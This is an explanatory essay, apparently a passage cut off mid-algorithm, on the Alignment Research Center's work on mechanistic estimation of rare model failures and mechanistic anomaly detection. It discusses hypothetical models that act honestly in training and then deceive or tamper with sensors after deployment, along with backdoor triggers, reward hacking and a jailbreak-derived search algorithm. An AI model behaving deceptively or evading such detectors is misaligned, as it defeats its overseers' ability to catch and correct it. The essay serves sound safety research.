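ARC now calls such methods mechanistic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay by an ARC researcher, gives the organisation's usual definition, which is that a mechanistic method never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to every part of a model as well as its final output. For example, someone using a mechanistic method can't infer that two neurons are correlated in general from their correlation on 100 samples.

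An example from the Alignment Research Center shows how strict this rule is. A function takes an input of *n* bits, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. The only available explanation is a simple heuristic argument that the function's average output is 0. An estimator runs the function on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but the Center says a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no reason to think that the other inputs behave like those 100. With *n* = 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. In Wu's version, the initial estimate is ½, and the 100 results barely change it.

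Someone who only wanted to know the average would not answer this way. Christiano and colleagues accept that strong enough evidence from examples should override a heuristic argument when someone has to place a bet. The rule is meant to make the estimator depend on reasons. If the function always returns 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and an estimator that has the explanation can answer 1. The rule makes more sense for a model that might be deceptive, since such a model would also give 100 good answers during testing.

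Avoiding randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be mechanistic. Wu points out that a program could choose its test inputs with a fixed formula whose outputs look random. It would give the same answer every time but still be generalising from examples. Conversely, ARC allows a mechanistic method to decide at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion about the rest.

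ARC also makes an exception for data about the world. No one can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help, so the estimator may learn this from samples. The justification is that training has shaped the model to look good to its developers, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped users' habits for that purpose. This seems reasonable for ordinary users but less so for attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately.

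ARC's researchers admit that none of this amounts to a formal definition. Hilton says they can confidently classify most methods they come across, but can't yet state the criterion in a way that would let other people check it. This is a serious gap, because ARC's central conjecture depends on the word.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic method with the right explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. In the version that the Alignment Research Center stands behind, the model *M* (which here includes the catastrophe detector) takes two inputs, a context *c* and a remainder *x*. We can think of *c* as the opening of a prompt and *x* as the rest. The principle is that for every architecture there is an estimator *G*, and for every setting θ of the model's weights there is an explanation π, no longer than roughly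 θ itself, such that for every error tolerance ε:

1. *G* takes about as long as running the model 1/ε² times, or less.
2. On average over random contexts, the squared error of *G* is at most ε² times the variance of the model's output: E꜀[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − Eₓ[*M*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E꜀[Varₓ *M*(*c*, *x*)].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

E means an average, Var means a variance, and the subscript shows which input varies. The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. For example, when ε = 0.01, the time limit allows 10,000 random runs, and the average of their outputs has an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

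The Alignment Research Center's first attempt had no context, so the explanation could simply have been the answer. If a model fails with probability 0.0000001, someone could write down that number as the explanation, and the estimator would only have to repeat it. With a context, the explanation has to work for an opening that its author couldn't know in advance. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so an explanation no longer than the model can't list an answer for each one and has to describe something general about how the model works.

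Ordinary sampling satisfies the first two conditions, so only the third gives the conjecture any content, and ARC can't define it. A critic could never formally refute the principle, because ARC could always dispute what counts as "mechanistic". ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on the word's meaning for the principle to guide their work.

The principle also guarantees very little about rare failures. Suppose a model fails with probability 10⁻⁷ and the estimator has time for 100,000 runs. The second condition then allows a squared error of about 10⁻¹². An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁴, so it would pass. An estimate of zero is accurate enough for any failure too rare to appear in the permitted number of runs. The Alignment Research Center hopes for more than the principle guarantees. It expects that a mechanistic method good enough to match sampling on every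 possible model will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure for it to use. Developers would need that extra accuracy to tell a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. The "train and explain" version of the principle addresses this. A training procedure turns random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, into a finished model. The claim is that for every such procedure, there is an explaining procedure that uses the same random choices to produce an explanation and needs at most a fixed multiple of the training computation. If explaining a model takes as much computation as training it, the total doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

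This version requires accuracy only on average, over both training runs and contexts. An estimator can meet that requirement while being badly wrong about a few models, and developers worry most about unusual models. The estimator also doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. The Alignment Research Center argues that this check is unnecessary if the explaining procedure produces accurate estimates on average. But a biased choice of arguments can easily distort an estimate, so this approach relies heavily on the explaining procedure being right.

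### Why a mechanistic method might keep up

To show why the principle might be true, the Alignment Research Center considers a circuit with 100 input bits whose output is 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. How could a mechanistic method do as well?

The difference is too large to be an accident of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated outputs, so the circuit must have structure that causes it. One possibility is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. The explanation can then list the resulting correlations, and the estimator doesn't have to run the circuit. Another possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations might give a 1. The explanation would then contain only the fact that the other 90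 bits don't matter, and the estimator would run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. This gives an exact answer with about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs.

With only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and assume that the others are evenly split. Its expected squared error will be about a quarter of sampling's, which is not a dramatic improvement. ARC claims only to match sampling in general because of cases like this, where the result depends on many effectively random details that can be learned only by checking them.

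### No coincidences

The argument about the circuit assumes that a large departure from the first guess always has a cause that someone could describe. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. Wu traces it to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The principle covers only surprising facts. Wu checked that the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones. There is probably no reason for this, but it isn't surprising, because it had about a 50% chance of being true.

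For example, the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but a heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, about three of them with *a* and *b* below a million. The prediction fails because the possible solutions aren't independent. Christiano and colleagues explain that an algebraic identity generates every large solution from a smaller one, so there can't be large solutions without small ones. Once we know this, the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

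Sometimes the first guess turns out to be right. ARC's example is whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. The natural guess is that the two kinds are equally common in the long run, and that their counts stay about as close as those of heads and tails in independent coin flips. Mathematicians have proved the first part. The second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about how the primes are distributed.

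The wider evidence is suggestive but informal. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments and had no formal test for bad ones. They also think mathematicians have adequately explained most well-studied patterns in mathematics, and that a thorough investigation would usually explain a new one within months or years. But some explanations took far longer. In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than they leave 1, and Christiano and colleagues believe many decades passed before anyone recognised the heuristic reason.

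A clear counterexample would be a pattern that heuristic arguments make astronomically unlikely, that holds in every case anyone checks, and that nobody can explain after years of serious effort. One example would be if twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point and nobody could find out why. Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because an explanation might still turn up. The best candidate that Christiano and colleagues know of is the consistency of the standard axioms of set theory. These axioms allow infinitely many proofs. If each had its own small chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would, but no one has found a contradiction. They suggest possible reasons for this but can't tell whether these would count as an explanation.

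The principle could also be true of mathematics without helping with neural networks. Checking every input always explains a circuit's behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues accept this as a valid explanation, but a very bad one, because it has as many steps as there are inputs and each step is a new coincidence. They suggest scoring an explanation on how expected it makes the result, with a penalty for length. ARC's length limit serves the same purpose. ARC thinks the limit is generous enough because a model with much more structure than its weights could describe would itself be an outrageous coincidence.

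The strongest evidence against ARC's programme would come from small trained networks. If researchers could watch a simple network learn and still couldn't produce an explanation that made mechanistic estimates accurate, it would be hard to keep believing in the method for large ones. In a 2026 essay, the ARC researcher wrote that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a model and using it to improve an estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

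### Explanations that nobody has to read

Most research on the insides of neural networks is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is doing in terms that people can understand, for example by finding the combination of activations that represents a particular concept. Wu sees two risks in relying on this. Researchers often have to assume that a model stores information in a certain way, and that assumption may be wrong for future models. Future models may also reason with concepts that have no human equivalent.

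People don't need to be able to understand the explanations that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for, because only the estimator uses them. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. In the formal conjecture, an explanation is a string of bits. In the algorithms ARC has built, according to Hilton, it might be something like a breakdown of a table of weights into simpler components. Christiano and colleagues place heuristic arguments between interpretability and formal proof. A machine can process a heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the argument is uncertain and open to revision, like an interpretation. They hope that heuristic arguments will be easier to produce than either proofs or interpretations for the largest models.

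If people can't read an explanation, researchers need another way to tell whether it is good. Hilton proposes to judge it by the estimates it makes possible. Researchers could choose some input distributions, give the explanation to an estimator and measure how accurate the estimates are. ARC had previously tried to define a good explanation in more abstract terms, such as how much it reduces the surprise of a result, but found it hard to say why an explanation needed those properties. The new test has an obvious purpose, and it gives interpretability researchers a score for comparing methods, which the field has often lacked.

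Hilton acknowledges that this isn't the only way to judge an explanation, and it leaves out some of what people want from one. A developer given an estimate of 10⁻⁴ learns that something is wrong, but may not learn what. Human understanding can also suggest new things to worry about. If researchers discovered that a model was keeping track of the date, they might wonder why, even if nobody had thought to test for it. An explanation that only an algorithm can use helps answer questions that developers have already expressed as an input distribution and a catastrophe detector.

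The test is also hardest to apply to very rare failures, where ARC most needs it. Researchers can check an estimate of one in a thousand by running the model, but not an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. They would have to trust the explanation for very rare failures because it had given accurate estimates for more common ones. That is an inference from observed to unobserved cases, which ARC forbids its estimators to make.

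## Could the same explanation show when a model behaves well for the wrong reason?

Even an exact value of *p* leaves out every catastrophe that the detector *C* misses. The Alignment Research Center expects that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to make a catastrophic output look harmless, and training it to lower *p* could teach it to do this more often. Sampling has the same weakness, because testers can only count the failures they recognise.

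ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output when the model produced it through a different internal cause than usual.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The idea grew out of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report its best estimate of what is true rather than its prediction of what a person would believe. The two differ when something has fooled the person.

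ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano, illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but a thief could take it and tamper with the cameras so that they still show it. The model may well represent internally whether the diamond is really there, since predicting the images requires predicting what the thief will do. But if the owner trains it to answer "is the diamond safe?" and grades the answers by looking at the images, the model could learn to answer "yes" whenever the images show the diamond, even if it has been stolen.

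Christiano suggests asking why the model predicts a diamond. A picture of a diamond is a specific pattern of millions of pixels. The views from different cameras match, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. A model wouldn't predict all this by chance, so something in its weights must account for it. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change.

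Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The images stay the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms changed. Christiano argues that this is true even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here there was a huge disturbance and somebody carefully restored the original arrangement.

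### From trusted data to a flag

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect trusted data, here a set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why it predicts a safe diamond on these data.
3. When the model predicts a safe diamond on a new input, check how much of that prediction the explanation accounts for.
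4. If it accounts for too little, flag the output.

In the general version, *f*(*x*) is a number that measures some property of the model's output on input *x*, and E[*f*] is its average on the trusted data. For a new input *x*\*, we want to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on the trusted data. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, so it can flag a strange input that the model processes normally and miss an ordinary input that the model processes in a strange way.

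A complete explanation may itself include tampering, because the model may give tampering some probability even if the trusted data contain no examples of it. Suppose the explanation consists of four mechanisms:

| Why the model predicts a safe diamond | Share of the effect on trusted data |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| The lock stops the thief | 4.9% |
| Guards stop the thief | 0.09% |
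| Somebody tampers with the cameras | 0.01% |

The developer can't tell which of these mechanisms are bad, but may be confident that the bad ones account for less than some small share ε of the effect. ARC calls a set of mechanisms "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect, and treats an output as suspicious if some plausibly good set doesn't account for it. With ε = 0.02%, a plausibly good set can leave out only tampering. The procedure therefore flags a diamond that appears safe because of tampering and passes one that the guards saved, without anyone having to label the mechanisms as good or bad.

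If the developer is less sure of the trusted data and sets ε at 0.1%, a plausibly good set can leave out the guards too, and an honest rescue will raise an alarm. Christiano considers such false alarms mild and manageable. The method also needs an explanation that divides naturally into separate mechanisms, because the test would be meaningless if a set could include or exclude any individual case.

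### Honest behaviour for a new reason

Christiano describes a much more severe kind of false alarm. If the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, then the AI's first clever defence against a thief is a new mechanism, and the procedure will flag it just as it would flag tampering. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an AI that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. It is hard to see how any definition of "the usual reason" could include this defence and still exclude tampering.

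Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off false alarms, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. Matolcsi isn't sure this disagreement means anything, because there is no working algorithm to test.

Christiano tentatively proposes adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is there, it causes both the camera image and the reading on the plate. A new defence still produces both readings through this common cause, because it keeps the diamond in place. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fool the camera and the plate separately. The procedure should therefore check whether the normal explanation accounts for the agreement between the sensors, as well as for each reading.

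A related test relies on the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If we could remove half of an honest AI's actions from the prediction, the thief might get the diamond, but all the cameras would show an empty vault. If we removed half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera might show a diamond and another might not. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but points out that the thief may be the one tampering, in which case removing half of the AI's actions would leave some cameras undefended and make an honest AI look guilty. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. The test may also miss an AI that hires people to do the tampering, since carrying out only half of that plan could result in no tampering at all.

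### One output instead of a probability

ARC's 2024 overview of its research treats low-probability estimation and anomaly detection as two uses for the same kind of explanation. The developer can estimate how often a defined event occurs under a distribution *D* before release, but detecting anomalies requires checking whether each output the model produces in use has an unusual cause.

Anomaly detection has a big advantage with hidden triggers because it checks each input as it arrives, so nobody has to find the trigger beforehand or design a distribution that contains it. If an attacker sends a secret password, the detector only has to flag that the model is now doing something different. Christiano expects this to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model that nobody has yet attacked. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, also lists random misbehavior as a case to catch.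 The model's activations should be unusual when it misbehaves, even though the input would be ordinary.

The disadvantage is that the warning comes late. Christiano hopes that developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input. But in some situations even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the output after the detector flags it. The check also has to use little enough compute to run on every input.

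ARC often studies a simpler version, which it calls safe distillation. A slow, trusted model *T* defines the right answers, and a faster model *U* learns to give the same ones. The task is to detect when *U*'s answer differs from *T*'s without running *T*. This makes clear what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi thinks the task is hardly any easier. Suppose *T* plays chess by searching every possible continuation and *U* is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match *U*'s activations to parts of *T*'s exhaustive search.

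It is also unclear whether the method would catch a deceptive model. Christiano's example is a model that predicts videos honestly during training because it wants to survive, then gives false answers after deployment to help a robot rebellion. During training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, its answers vary with its strategy. Christiano hopes a detector could tell these two sources of variation apart.

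Matolcsi objects that such a model does everything for the same reason, to gain power in the long run, including being honest in training and betraying its developers. Whether the explanation separates the betrayal from the honesty therefore depends on how finely it divides the model's reasoning. A coarse division could miss the betrayal, while a fine one would catch it but raise more false alarms about honest behaviour in new situations. Matolcsi never understood why ARC expects there to be a division that avoids both problems.

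### Experiments with activations

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like" names) and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like" names). The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging the sentiment of a text.

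The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random Bob example gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| What the detector measures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
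|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average trusted activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Isolation from the nearest trusted activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Isolation, using estimated effects of activations on the answer | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Unusual variation, using unlabelled test data as well | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average detector scored at least 0.89 on each of the five arithmetic tasks but only 0.42 to 0.53 on the other five. In three of the low-scoring tasks, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hard questions, so there was nothing to detect. But it had clearly learned to do so in the sentiment task, where the average score was still only 0.53.

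Even the better AUROCs would be far too low for rare failures. If normal and anomalous scores both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 could catch about 20% of anomalies while flagging 1% of normal outputs. If people used the model a billion times a day, the detector would raise about 10 million false alarms daily. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

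One result supports looking inside the model. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and nobody could identify these cases from the answer alone. On Mistral, the isolation detector scored 0.84 when Alice and Bob would have agreed and 0.81 when they would have disagreed. However, the detector may partly have been recognising the kind of name in the prompt. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the experiment with only the names Alice and Bob, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detector relied on the names.

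None of these detectors used an explanation in ARC's sense. They compared statistics of a new example with statistics of trusted ones, which is an inference from observed behaviour and so not mechanistic by ARC's definition. The detectors in the table's third row came closest, because they measured something about causes: they estimated how the answer would change if the researchers replaced parts of the activations with their averages. But *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report by the research group EleutherAI, found that no such method consistently beat detectors that used only the activations. The estimated effects did help in some cases. For example, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the isolation detector scored 0.51 on Mistral with activations and 0.96 with estimated effects.

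EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports two further attempts. One used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. The other used a function trained to convert activations into a simpler distribution. At best, both did about as well as measuring distance on the raw activations. EleutherAI called the results discouraging because detection failed even on some tasks where Llama was clearly following the faulty rules. EleutherAI lowered the work's priority until someone had a substantially new approach.

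*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing inputs by how far the model's behaviour on them depends on the same parameters. This is closer to testing whether two outputs share a mechanism, but it still defines normal behaviour by a set of trusted examples rather than by an explanation of them. These experiments therefore show the limits of some statistical substitutes for an explanation, but do not test ARC's own proposal.

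### An idea on hold

ARC doesn't yet have a version of this idea to test. In the 2026 essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of ARC lists anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan. Winer thinks it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of Winer's colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models perform well at all. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, similarly writes in *Returning to ARC* that the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations in the first place.

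Despite these objections, Matolcsi has more hope for anomaly detection than for low-probability estimation. A footnote to *Low Probability Estimation* predicts that anomaly detection won't solve alignment in the worst case but may produce techniques useful alongside other safety methods. For example, Matolcsi favours experiments that add noise to a model's activations to see whether it reveals signs of deception. Such experiments could be useful without any explanation of the model, so Matolcsi's optimism does little to support ARC's larger claim. An ARC researcher who commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* counted false alarms among the most serious objections, and described both applications as proofs of concept that ARC might revise.

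For now, the case for explanations rests mainly on low-probability estimation, where ARC can at least state what success would mean. But the detector could still be fooled. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests a partial solution that needs only an estimator. The estimator would give the probability that something would look "horribly wrong" if people investigated an incident. Nobody would have to carry out the investigation, so it could be far more thorough than any real detector. The hypothetical could even include shutting down every AI system first, so that none could interfere.

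Christiano thinks answering such questions would achieve most of what ARC wants. But the estimate would still miss a takeover that people wouldn't notice even after a full investigation. Christiano says ARC would have to cover that case by returning to the unsolved problem of defining what we care about by the causes of our observations rather than the observations themselves.

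## Which methods did better in small language models?

Low-probability estimation, unlike anomaly detection, is defined well enough that researchers can compare methods. Wu and Hilton compared methods that search for failing inputs with methods that extrapolate from a model's activations, and the search methods did better. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a new activation method and different scoring, and the search methods came last.

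### The test

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary a score called a logit. In the experiment, each model always output the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness came from the choice of input.

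Wu and Hilton used a harmless rare event to stand in for a catastrophe. They chose a target token at random, such as "tree" in Hilton's example, and counted an input as a failure if the model gave that token the highest logit.

Of the eight input distributions, one produced strings of hexadecimal characters, another produced scraps of Python code ending in a colon, and a third produced "He screamed" or "She screamed" followed by random capitals and punctuation. Each token was independent of the others, so even the distribution of English words produced a jumble instead of sentences. But independence makes it easy to calculate the probability of any input, which importance sampling requires.

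For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They had measured these probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about as much computation as 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs. In that many naive samples, a target token has a 48% chance of appearing at least once if its probability is 10⁻⁵, and a 0.007% chance if it is 10⁻⁹.

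The "true" probabilities are also estimates, and the smallest are rough. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability has a typical error of about 48%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) criticises the benchmark for relying on so few occurrences.

### Searching with importance sampling

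Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution *Q*, under which the target token appears more often, and then corrects for the change. If *D*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of input *x* under the two distributions and *t* is the target token, then

*p* = E over *x* from *Q* of [ (*D*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)) × 1(*M*(*x*) = *t*) ],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If *Q* makes a failing input a thousand times more likely, that input counts as only a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is correct on average as long as *Q* gives some probability to every input that produces *t*.

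Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when the last two input tokens are "apple" and "blossom". Under *D*, each of these tokens has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in its position, so *p* = 10⁻⁶. If *Q* raises each chance to a half, a quarter of the inputs will produce "tree", and each of those inputs will have a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶. The average is a quarter of this, or 10⁻⁶, which equals *p*. A hundred samples from *Q* give a typical error of about 17%. Naive sampling would need about 33 million samples to be as accurate.

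Now suppose that another pair of tokens, just as common under *D*, also produces "tree", and that *Q* makes this pair even rarer. The true probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, but a hundred samples will almost certainly still give about 10⁻⁶, and you couldn't tell from them that half the failures are missing. Hilton explains that the ideal *Q* would make all failing inputs more likely by the same factor. Finding such a *Q* is harder than attacking a model, because an attacker needs only one way to make it fail.

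Wu and Hilton tested two ways of constructing *Q*. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling keeps the positions independent and changes the probability of each token at each position:

*Qᵢ*(*v*) ∝ *Dᵢ*(*v*) × exp(*sᵢ*(*v*)/*T*).

Here *Dᵢ*(*v*) is the original probability of token *v* at position *i*. The score *sᵢ*(*v*) is a gradient-based estimate of how much *v* at position *i* contributes to the target's logit, averaged over inputs from *Q*. The temperature *T* controls how far *Q* can move from *D*. At *T* = 1, if one token's score is 2.3 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other token increases about tenfold. At a very high temperature, *Q* is almost identical to *D*, and the method is no better than naive sampling.

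This method works well if each token has about the same effect whatever the other tokens are. The Alignment Research Center gives an example where it wouldn't, in which the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The effect of each of those tokens then depends on the other, which can't be represented by giving each token a separate score.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the whole input at once:

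*Q*(*x*) ∝ *D*(*x*) × exp(*Mₜ*(*x*)/*T*),

where *Mₜ*(*x*) is the target's logit on input *x*. This *Q* can favour combinations of tokens, but there is no direct way to draw samples from it. The method instead takes a random walk through possible inputs:

1. Start with an input and choose one of its positions at random.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the target's logit, and draw a replacement that is likely to be one of them.
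3. Either move to the new input or stay at the old one, with a probability set so that the walk eventually visits each input as often as *Q* requires.
4. Repeat many times, then calculate the estimate from the visited inputs, giving weight only to those that produce the target token.

Wu and Hilton adapted the second step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that attackers can use to write jailbreaks. ARC counts both importance sampling methods as black-box, although they use gradients. Both give an estimate of zero until they find an input that makes the model fail.

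### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs from *D*, fit a simple probability distribution to the values computed at the end of the network, and calculate how often the target token would score highest under that distribution. They don't need to find a failing input.

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, subtracts the highest logit from the target's logit on each input. The difference is zero when the target has the highest logit. The method assumes this difference follows a normal distribution. If it averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, then zero is five standard deviations above the average, and the estimated probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. With a standard deviation of 2.2, the estimate would be nearly ten times as high, so small errors in the fit can change it greatly.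 According to Hilton, a normal distribution that matched the bulk of the logits didn't match their tails, which determine the probability of rare events.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption, that two parts of the model's final activation are independent. This activation is a list of 512 numbers that one more linear step turns into logits. QLD splits it into *a*, the part along a single direction that is especially relevant to the target token, and *b*, the rest. Because QLD treats the two as independent, it can combine any observed *a* with any observed *b*, making *n*² synthetic samples from *n* real ones.

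As a tiny example, suppose each part is a single number and the target token wins whenever *a* + *b* is at least 10. Four ordinary inputs give these values:

| Input | *a* | *b* | *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The target never wins on these inputs, so naive sampling gives an estimate of zero. But one of the 16 ways to combine an *a* with a *b*, 6 + 5, reaches 10, so QLD's estimate is 1/16.

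In the experiment, the target token had to score higher than 48,261 others. For any given *b*, the values of *a* that achieve this form a single interval, so a program can sort the *a* values once and count how many fall into each interval instead of checking every pair. With 65,536 samples, QLD can cover 4.3 billion combinations, so its smallest nonzero estimate is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Wu and Hilton chose the direction for *a* by finding the smallest change to an average activation that would make the model output the target. They measured the size of the change after "whitening" the activations, which means transforming them so that the components are uncorrelated and vary equally. QLD works best if *a* and *b* contribute about equally to the rare event. If the event depended almost entirely on *b*, pairing it with different values of *a* would add little.

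QLD also depends on *a* and *b* being independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. The values in the table are uncorrelated too, yet the one large *b* occurs with a middling *a*. If a large *b* never occurs with a large *a* in this model, the true probability is zero, not the 1/16 that QLD estimates. More samples wouldn't correct the error, because QLD doesn't use information about which *a* came with which *b*.

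QLD applies the presumption of independence from ARC's theory once, at the end of the computation. The next step in ARC's theory would be to look for connections between *a* and *b* and revise the estimate, but QLD uses the first estimate without revising it.

### How Wu and Hilton scored the estimates

If a method estimates a probability as *p̂* when the true value is *p*, the Itakura–Saito loss is

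*p*/*p̂* − ln(*p*/*p̂*) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate. It depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so being wrong by a factor of ten costs the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. But underestimates cost much more than overestimates:

| Estimate is wrong by a factor of | Loss if too high | Loss if too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 992 |

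The loss grows roughly in proportion to the factor by which an estimate is too low, because *p̂* is in the denominator, but only with the logarithm of the factor by which an estimate is too high. (ARC's blog summary of the paper swaps the two probabilities in the formula, which would reverse this asymmetry.) The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so when the true probability is uncertain, reporting its expected value gives the lowest loss on average.

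An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every estimate *x* to *ax*ᶜ + *b* before scoring it. They fitted the constants *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each combination of method, model and distribution, using the true probabilities of the other target tokens. Naive sampling appears in the results as a method that always guesses the same constant, because the adjustment turns its estimates of zero into that constant.

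### Search came first

At all three model sizes, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit was barely better than a constant guess. The independent-token method did best on the smaller models and the Metropolis–Hastings method on the larger ones. ARC attributes this to larger models being less like linear functions and responding more to combinations of tokens. Performance also varied considerably between the input distributions.

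Hilton summed up black-box methods as "kind of in the lead". He says he and Wu put a lot of effort into the methods they tested, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that more advanced black-box methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better. Wu and Hilton didn't try these because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

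Parulekar and Liu's new method also works on activations, but it replaces recombination with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of much more common ones. Reaching the top of a tall staircase may be very unlikely, but someone who has reached one step may have a good chance of reaching the next. The probability of reaching the top is the product of the chances at each step.

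In their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, the height on the staircase is a score *s*, the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The target wins when *s* reaches zero. For a series of levels *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₖ = 0,

Pr[*s* ≥ 0] = Pr[*s* ≥ *L*₁] × Pr[*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁] × … × Pr[*s* ≥ *L*ₖ | *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁].

The algorithm estimates each factor in turn:

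1. Fit a probability distribution to the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, and start with 2,000 of those activations.
2. Set the next level so that 40% of the 2,000 reach it. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
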